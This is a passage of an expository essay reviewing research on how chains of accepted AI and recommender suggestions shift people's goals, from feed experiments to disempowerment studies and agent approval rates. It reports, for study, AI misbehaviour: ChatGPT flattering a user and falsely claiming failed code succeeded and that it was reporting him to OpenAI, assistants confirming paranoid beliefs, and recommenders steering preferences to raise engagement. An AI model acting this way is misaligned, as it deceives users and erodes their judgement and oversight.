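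These judges had the original in front of them. A reviewer who sees only the latest version would find changes harder to detect, because a consistent text contains no sign of what it used to say. Suppose the baker's first plan said she might supply a café or two. An assistant changes this to "will supply cafés" and then adjusts the staffing, budget and opening hours to fit. If she reread the plan, she would find it consistent. She could discover the change only from memory or an earlier draft, and the choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt her memory. Kaliutau tested models, not people, so how often a human author would miss such a change remains to be measured.

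### Code that developers accepted

Software projects are closer to a chain of approved steps, because developers decide what to keep. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a program in which an AI agent can edit many files at once. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

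In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. The code's complexity rose by 41 percent, warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30 percent, and both increases persisted. Further analysis indicated that these increases slowed later work, since developers have to understand complex code before they can safely change it.

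Developers can easily approve added complexity because they usually ask whether a change works, and a change can work while making the next one harder. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that extend their own earlier code, therefore measures deterioration separately from whether the code runs correctly. One of its measures tracks how much of the program's branching logic sits in functions that are already complicated, because agents tend to patch new logic into an existing function instead of spreading it across several simpler ones. The other counts duplicated and needlessly wordy code. Each patch may be the quickest sensible fix, but the developer who accepts it may also be giving up a cleaner design that would have been easy to build a month earlier. If so, the developer loses alternatives over the chain of edits, in addition to missing some of the changes.

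Teams chose whether to adopt Cursor, so those planning a burst of rapid, messy work may have been more likely to start using it. Matching projects on six months of earlier activity reduces this problem but can't remove it. The tools also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents may write tidier code. The figures also don't measure how carefully anyone read the changes. He and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which developers accepted 84 percent of 567 contributions written with Claude Code, another coding agent, but a developer can accept a contribution after an hour's thought or after a glance at the test results.

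The slowdown is the best sign that some developers would have regretted the result, because they were presumably using Cursor to work faster. He and colleagues did not ask the developers whether they regretted it. For a prototype that its makers meant to throw away after a month, the early speed may well have been worth the messier code.

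## Recommender systems in simulation and in the field

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees next. It makes her small offers all day, which she accepts by clicking or declines by scrolling past, and it learns from her responses what to offer next. The baker's assistant worked in much the same way, so recommenders are the closest thing to a suggesting assistant that researchers have studied on a large scale. A click is much weaker approval than stepwise endorsement, because few people stop to think before they watch another video. But recommenders still provide evidence on whether a long run of accepted offers changes the standard by which a person judges the next one.

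### Feedback loops

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output changes the data it later learns from. A viewer's tastes affect what she clicks, her clicks affect what the system recommends, and its recommendations may affect her tastes. If she watches more cycling videos every month, we can't tell from her viewing history whether the system found an interest she already had or created a new one.

A feedback loop can also preserve the effects of a brief intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from people's behavior during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. These people were still using the platform more after the campaign ended.

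Feedback loops don't always narrow people's tastes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders can lead each person to explore more widely while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. For example, if a million listeners all discover the same three bands, each listener's tastes broaden, but the listeners become more alike.

### The next click and the long run

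A recommender's effect on people depends partly on how far ahead it plans. A system that maximizes the next click offers whatever the viewer is most likely to click now, while one that maximizes her clicks over several months may offer her less appealing items at first if they will turn her into someone who clicks more.

The second system changes her even if nobody programs it to, because the plan with the highest total includes changing her. The 2024 paper on changing reward functions found the same incentive in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

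Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes may be more profitable than others because a platform has more content for them, or because they are stronger and so produce more clicks. By then, companies including YouTube and Meta had worked on recommenders trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence such systems have in practice.

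### Simulating a preference shift

A *preference shift* occurs when a system's choices change what a person wants. To study these shifts, Carroll and colleagues simulated users, because researchers cannot directly observe a real person's preferences. They represented each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points in the same direction as the user's taste, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

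In each round, the recommender shows a mix of items and the user picks one. She is more likely to pick an item that is common in the mix or close to her taste. She also expects future feeds to resemble the current one, and her taste tends to shift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes started around 130 degrees. They made the users' choices more predictable near 80 degrees and much more predictable near 270, so a recommender could get the most engagement from users it had moved to 270, about 140 degrees from where they began. An item that perfectly suits a user at 270 has a value of 1 to her, but would have had a value of about −0.77 to her at the start.

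A company that wanted to predict such a shift before releasing a new recommender would have only records of what people saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated records, 7,500 histories of ten rounds each. The network estimated a user's current taste from her history, and they predicted her next pick from that estimate using an assumed rule for how taste leads to choice. Training adjusted the network until these predictions matched the picks in the records.

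To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers had it make a recommendation, recorded the network's predicted choice as if a user had made it, and repeated the process. Averaging many such runs shows how people's tastes are likely to change. The network's estimates were almost as good as those of a method that knew exactly how the simulated users changed.

### The safe-shift penalty

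Forecasting how far people would move does not settle whether they should. Carroll and colleagues chose a few *safe shifts*, which they trusted not to be especially harmful, and measured how far a recommender took people from those. They did not try to define a good change.

The user's preferences are compared with her initial ones, which treats any change as suspect, and with those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The ideal comparison would be with someone who could see all the content and choose freely from it. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, since they at least remove the system's choices.

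Let $x_t$ be the item she picks in round $t$, $u_t$ her taste at that moment, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ her taste in the comparison case. The distance between the two paths is

$$D = \sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \right),$$

where each product is the value of the item to someone with that taste. The distance is large when she enjoys things that her other self would not.

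The penalized recommender maximizes engagement minus a multiple of each distance. If both multiples are one third, the present user's score for an item loses two thirds of its weight, and what remains is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\, x_t \cdot u_t + \tfrac{1}{3}\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}.$$

This gives equal weight to the present user, the original user and the user she would have become with random recommendations, which is very close to Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves.

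The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Who scores the items | Next-click system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user as she is in each round | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user as she was at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system moved most users to the same region of the circle. They liked what it showed them, but by their original preferences it was worthless on average. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen this system, which changed people most. The next-click system pushed people in the same direction but less far, so its short-sightedness protected them only partly.

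The penalty kept users much closer to both comparison paths. It also reduced engagement by 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and left the penalized system with less engagement than even the next-click system. A company that earns money from engagement might not accept that loss.

These results come from systems trained on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained and evaluated the long-run system using only the network's predictions, the network still ranked the penalized version above the unpenalized one, but it gave the unpenalized version a combined score of 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. A company relying on such an audit would have picked the better system but badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one.

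### How much depends on the simulated user

Carroll and colleagues designed the circle so that a system optimizing for the long run would gain by changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that real settings may not have this property. The simulation therefore shows what can happen when a system gains this way, not how often systems do. It also leaves out a real user's option to put down the phone, because simulated users had to pick something in every round. Their tastes responded only to what they expected to see in their feeds, so the simulation doesn't capture how people change their minds as they learn about the world.

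The random recommendations also shifted people's tastes in the simulation, moving them towards 80 degrees, the opposite direction from the other systems. If a company applied the method to existing users, earlier recommenders would already have changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues built a second model to estimate a person's original tastes from her later choices, but predictions that relied on it were somewhat less accurate.

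A different assumption about users can produce a more hopeful result. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher (2025) modelled a user who adjusts how much recommended content she consumes. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting her opinion directly, and she can prefer this arrangement even though she consumes less. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* warns that modelling choices strongly affect simulation results. We need experiments with real people to find out which simulated user is more realistic.

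### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement.

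They recruited active US users that summer and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. They could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users, in each case compared with users who kept their original feed.

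| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on their hostility towards the other party, and these estimates were precise. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents,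 although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

The algorithm favored posts in the same political direction as the shift. Compared with the chronological feed, it was 20 percent more likely to show conservative posts and 3 percent more likely to show liberal ones. It also showed posts from political activists 27 percent more often and posts from news organizations 58 percent less often.

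Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. People who had the algorithm switched on followed a larger number of conservative activists. A few hundred participants let the researchers record their feeds at the end. Among them, people who had been switched to the algorithm would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than people who had stayed on that feed throughout. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts, because they came from accounts people now followed.

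Following an account takes one click, but the account then supplies posts every day until the user unfollows it. This path dependence, like that of the baker's van, continues after the system that suggested the account is gone.

However, the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those whose views did not shift back when it was switched off were a different group, most of whom had kept the default feed. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how much they liked to control what they saw.

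The difference between the two directions is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off had undone the effect, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12 in the larger group, and with 3,759 people the researchers would almost certainly have detected a fall of that size. Instead it rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

It is unclear whether these people were led where they would not have wanted to go, because the survey had no question about whether they endorsed the change. Their satisfaction with life stayed about the same. A person who sees more activists and fewer news reports may have been persuaded without becoming better informed, but she may also have met arguments that were missing from her old feed.

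### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier and larger experiments had found no such effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, polarization on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

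The default feed changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around that time to limit false claims about voter fraud. They estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent. This mainly undermines the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. It could also have affected the results on attitudes, because the algorithm was showing people less untrustworthy content than usual.

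Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm on but had it show fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 people, posts from like-minded sources fell from 54 to 36 percent of the feed for three months, or from about 143 a day to 92. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

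People partly offset the change, as they were more likely than the control group to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it for ethical reasons, and they warned that an increase might have a larger effect.

### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested adding slant instead of removing it in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched,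 while for others the four were evenly split. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who got balanced ones. But nearly all the effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The largest exception was a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one experiment who had started with a conservative video.

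Of these studies, the fourth experiment came closest to testing escalation. It showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating series had no detectable extra effect on opinion. The side the videos took had a small effect on moderates' opinions, so the experiment could detect some persuasion. This counts against the idea that gradual escalation is powerful in itself, at least within one sitting. But participants did not choose any of the videos, so the experiment did not test whether accepting each step changes a person's standard.

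Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become more extreme along a chain. Extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. The researchers do not rule out effects over months or years, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Reconciling the results

The X and Meta experiments conflict less when we compare their effects on the same outcomes. Like the Meta experiments, the one on X found no effect on hostility towards the other party. It did affect opinions about current events and policy priorities, but these are probably easier to change. Someone can change her mind about a foreign president without changing her party. This can't explain the whole conflict, though, because the Meta experiments also measured people's positions on political issues and found no effect.

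The direction of the change also matters. Most people in the Meta experiments had been using an algorithmic feed before the researchers switched it off, like the people on X for whom switching it off had no effect. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed, three months without it might have come too late. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving a platform, which also removes the followed accounts, has sometimes had political effects. One such experiment, in 2018, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023, updated in 2025) describes a larger one, in which some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users left for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.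 These results are consistent with the explanation that the algorithm's influence persists through followed accounts, but they don't confirm it, because people who leave a platform also lose its advertisements and their friends' posts, and gain free time.

The platforms differ too. About half the posts in the recorded X feeds were political, compared with about 7 percent of what the typical Facebook user saw. A change to the algorithm on X therefore alters much more of a person's political reading. Platforms also differ in how long they preserve a choice. Followed accounts on X stay on a user's list, but Liu and colleagues cite a study with automated accounts in which YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting a history of extremist viewing once the account switched to moderate videos.

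The simplest explanation is that the effect on X was partly luck. The estimate comes from 1,206 people, and the true effect could be a third as large. Another team should repeat the experiment, preferably with people who are new to a platform. Some would have a chronological feed throughout, while others would have the algorithm for two months and then lose it. Half of this second group would also lose the accounts they had followed because of the algorithm. If only that half moved back towards their earlier views, the accounts would be responsible for the lasting change in the other half. The researchers could then show everyone the accounts they had started following and ask which they wanted to keep, as a simple test of endpoint endorsement.

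### From a feed to an assistant

Unlike a feed, which shows posts without explaining why, an assistant usually gives reasons for its suggestions. The baker, for example, could check whether couriers really charged more than a van would cost. Reasons make bad suggestions easier to catch, but they can also make suggestions more persuasive. In the eight-week study of covert persuasion, the chatbot that argued openly and at length influenced people far more than the one that slipped in an occasional remark.

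A person can also question an assistant. The baker could ask what her business would look like without the van, or how far the current plan was from her first one. A user of X can scroll past a post or unfollow an account, but she cannot ask her feed what it would have shown her if she had never followed anyone it suggested. The baker benefits only if she asks, though, and a sycophantic assistant might give her the answer she hoped for.

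Perhaps most importantly, an assistant works on goals that the person has put into words, while a recommender has to infer them from her clicks. Carroll and colleagues needed a separate model to guess what their users had wanted at the start. The baker could have told her assistant on the first day that she wanted a bench by the window and no debt. A designer trying to limit how far an assistant takes someone could use that record as a baseline, and it would be a much better one than random recommendations. But she also restates her goals along the way, and by step 10 she was describing the counter in terms of its share of sales. An assistant that always worked from her latest description would lose the original baseline.

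None of these differences removes the incentive that comes from planning for the long run. Suppose a company trained an assistant to maximize how much people use it over a year. The owner of a delivery firm with three vans and a large loan has schedules, repayments and staff to ask about every day, while the owner of a corner bakery may have one question a week. Training would then reward suggestions that led towards the delivery firm, even if each was sensible and came with a true reason.

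## What records of real AI use show

Simulations can show that an assistant might gain by leading people where they would not have wanted to go, but measuring how often this happens requires records of real conversations. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, holds millions of these records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

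### What the study measured

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into ranking the economy above the environment, against her own values. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

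Changing what people do or giving them advice they follow does not in itself count as disempowerment. For example, a walker who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but she still knows where she is and where she wants to go.

Applying this definition requires knowing a person's real values, and transcripts rarely reveal them. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could disempower someone. Doctors have this potential too, even if they never misuse it, because they control prescriptions and explain illnesses to people who can't easily check what they say.

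The potential takes three forms. In *reality distortion*, the assistant could give a person false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. In *value judgement distortion*, she leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether she is a good person. In *action distortion*, she hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to her partner. Each form has four levels, from none to severe. Action distortion is mild if she asks for advice on small decisions but still makes the final choice, and severe if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

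The baker would score low on all three. Her assistant told her nothing false, and she thought about every suggestion before deciding. The study mostly measures how often people stop judging for themselves, so it could miss a chain of steps that someone approved carefully.

### How the classifiers worked

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as technical help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for their potential for harm. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret. Software then grouped similar conversations, and a model described each group without quoting anyone at length.

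To check the ratings, Sharma and colleagues had a person rate 50 conversations for the three forms of potential and for four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the assistant. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except the severe ones. In a separate test, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

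Even a low error rate matters when counting rare cases. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140, which is 1 percent of those that passed the filter. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1 percent of the harmless conversations that passed the filter, those errors alone could account for the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. Missed cases would make the figure too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

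### How often it happened

The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Form | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

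Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, compared with about 5 percent of those about health, about 1.2 percent of those about business and finance, and under 1 percent of those about software. The baker's conversations would fall under business and finance.

These are shares of conversations, not of people. If the 8 percent were spread evenly, someone who talked to an assistant about her relationship thirty times would have a $1 - 0.92^{30}$, or about 92 percent, chance of at least one conversation with moderate or severe potential. If all the conversations with that potential came from a small group of heavy users, most people would never have one. The study did not link conversations by the same person, so its data are consistent with either possibility.

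Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June. New Claude models released shortly before could explain this, but the increase was gradual. People may also have grown more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

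### Escalation and regret

Most of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential escalated. In one group of severe cases, people first suspected that someone was watching or following them. The assistant treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the suspicions grew into beliefs about elaborate plots involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies. The assistant rarely invented facts in such conversations. More often, it agreed with what people already believed, and they built on its agreement.

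The other two forms were mostly stable. People kept asking whether they had been wrong in a quarrel, or came back for the next message to send, without handing over increasingly important decisions. A substantial minority of conversations with action distortion potential did escalate. A model classified all these patterns from descriptions of groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found that these descriptions did not always match the transcripts.

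In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote people's romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending. In another group of about 50, people clearly regretted sending messages that Claude had written or coached them on to partners, relatives or former partners. They came back saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their regret is direct evidence that approval at the time can be mistaken. But many regretted the message at once, so their cases don't show small approvals adding up to a large unwanted change.

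People who had acted on false beliefs mostly went on believing them. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and they still approved afterward of what they had done. Carlsmith's worry about self-ratification applies here, but these people were also wrong about the facts, so we can say something went wrong without deciding whether their earlier or later selves have the authority to judge.

The study could detect regret only if someone returned to the same conversation and expressed it. A person who regrets a message is more likely to tell a friend, or nobody, and someone whose values have slowly changed may not feel any regret. This is one reason the lack of completed cases of value judgement distortion in the study is weak evidence that none occurred.

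For all three forms, people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were below average when people seemed to regret what they had done, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. This matches the experiments on sycophancy, in which people preferred the replies that agreed with them. Nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message, so the ratings can't prove that people liked these conversations because of the potential for harm.

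Companies often train assistants with a *preference model*, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 invented conversations designed to draw an assistant into taking over a person's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. On this evidence, training with such a model would neither create the problem nor remove it.

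### Whether single instances add up

Sharma and colleagues argue that instances of disempowerment compound. Someone who acts on a false belief, or on a value that isn't hers, changes her circumstances, and she makes her next decisions in those new circumstances. Over time she may become less likely to live in a way that suits her, perhaps without realizing it, much as people can lose themselves in a relationship for decades.

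This could happen even if the assistant had no further influence. A woman who ends a relationship with a scripted message must make next month's decisions about housing and money without her partner, whoever advises her. Of the four routes, this is closest to lost alternatives, and it is most plausible when a step is hard to reverse.

The data don't show whether the argument is right, because the researchers examined each conversation in isolation. The baker's twelve suggestions might have taken forty conversations over two years, and each conversation would have looked like sensible business advice. The conversation about the loan would probably not have mentioned the bench by the window. Even a full set of her transcripts would show what she originally wanted only if she had described it at the start, and people may leave out what they take for granted when they tell an assistant what they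 want. Sharma and colleagues recommend following people across many conversations, interviewing them and running randomized trials.

### Approving an agent's actions

*Agents* are AI systems that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands. Many ask for permission as they go, so researchers can count approvals directly from their records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience with Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked before each action unless the user changed the settings.

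People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people still supervise the agent as they gain experience, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than checking every action.

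Records from Anthropic's own staff fit the idea that users' trust in Claude Code was earned. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while they went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3.

The increase in interruptions is harder to interpret. People who have switched off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action before it happens, so they can only interrupt. An agent that doesn't stop for permission may also do more in a single turn, which leaves more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

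Later data give more reason to suspect fading attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action. Most such actions are harmless, so approving them could be good judgement. To test this, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding project and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

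Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasize the weakness of human review. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Still, they refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which would not happen if they were only getting better at telling when to trust the agent.

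Both explanations can be true, because trust that the agent has earned can make people less attentive. After fifty harmless requests, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless, and people who expect that read less carefully. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could occasionally insert a harmless but clearly unwanted action into people's own projects and check whether experienced users catch it more or less often than new ones.

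These records are mainly evidence about unnoticed differences, because approving a step without reading it is not stepwise endorsement. People also seem to judge more actively when they can see where the work is going. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of these rejections may have been about a detail, and plans may contain more to object to. Once work was under way, people rarely interrupted to change its direction. In the earlier study, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and only 5 percent changed the request.

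### What daily users say they gained

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked people how months of using AI had affected their lives. Between April and July 2025, they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot daily. The main participants recorded videos about three notable experiences, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Four people in each city also brought a friend or relative to a further interview so the researchers could compare their accounts.

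People most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. For some, this was practical, such as fixing a door or writing better emails. Others said they understood their emotions better or could hold their own with their child's doctors. Rhonda, an American business owner, said AI was "bringing out a version of me that I need to be". She credited it with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult.

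An assistant that had protected Rhonda's baseline while she was in the cult might have helped keep her there. Her later approval would be weak evidence on its own, but many outsiders would agree with her in this case.

Other cases are harder to judge. Angela had lost a parent, felt estranged from friends and family, and worked several jobs. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If it had told her firmly that she must leave, Sharma and colleagues' classifier could have flagged the conversation as a risk to her judgement, but Angela would say the same advice gave her control of her life. We can't tell from a transcript or an interview what she would have done without the chatbot.

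Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives, like Angela, tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. People with little confidence in their own judgement deferred to it more. Lila repeatedly got stuck revising work emails because she assumed ChatGPT wrote better than she could. Isaac, who had felt in control of his life since childhood, used AI often but reported no change in that feeling.

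People kept using chatbots even after serious mistakes. Ten hours before Rhonda's meeting with investors, a chatbot failed to deliver the presentation it had promised her, but she kept using it because she thought she had gained more than she had lost. Many participants also worried about what might happen later. Uli, who relied on chatbots for emotional support after a medical diagnosis, thought he could get stuck on them and "drift away completely".

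The researchers, most of whom worked at Google or a partner firm, acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They recruited current heavy users, so the sample probably excluded people who had regretted using AI and given it up. The study is good evidence that people can value where using AI has led them, but it doesn't show how common that is.

### Two long conversations

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after his son showed him a video about it. Over the next three weeks, he spent 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on the transcript, describes how this happened.

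Brooks remarked that current mathematical models of the world seemed too flat, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He offered more ideas, and it helped him turn them into a theory. When he asked for proof, it first wrote real programs to crack encryption, but they made little progress, and it then falsely reported that they had succeeded. A real result would have endangered computer systems everywhere, so Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies at ChatGPT's urging. When hardly anyone answered, ChatGPT told him that the findings were too serious for people to respond to.

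Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real. It reassured him every time. He finally described the whole story to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT, it eventually admitted that the work was not sound. He felt devastated and betrayed.

The reporters then gave short excerpts from the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini rejected the story when it arrived all at once but went along with it one message at a time. The two tests also used different prompts, since Brooks had asked Gemini whether the story was true, while the reporters asked the models to continue it.

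Experts disagreed about Brooks's mental state. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, also read the transcript. Adler found that ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

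Nolan reports that researchers had counted at least 17 such cases by October 2025. His story shows how far a series of small confirmations can take someone, but like the case of the poet in Guangdong, it offers little evidence about people whose assistants tell them the truth.

A software developer's account, *Six Exchanges From Adapter to Empire*, is closer to the baker's situation. He wanted a small plug-in to analyse his journal, with an adapter for switching between AI models. His assistant proposed a fallback in case one model failed, and then a system in which several models would agree on an answer. That meant deciding which private data should go to which model, which required an audit trail, which in turn required monitoring. This took about six exchanges. When he reread them a year later, he thought that no step had been exactly wrong but that "the path is wrong".

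The assistant had also told him that he was pioneering the future of software development, and he thought this flattery made it embarrassing to ask for something smaller. When he later asked Claude what had gone wrong, it answered that its own enthusiasm was the cause. This answer is poor evidence, because a model can write a convincing explanation of an old transcript without access to what produced that transcript.

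He stopped after he pasted the whole exchange into ChatGPT and asked for a sanity check. Like Brooks, he got a different answer by showing another AI system the whole project at once. But both men already suspected that something was wrong, and someone with no doubts might never have asked.

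## Safeguards an assistant could apply

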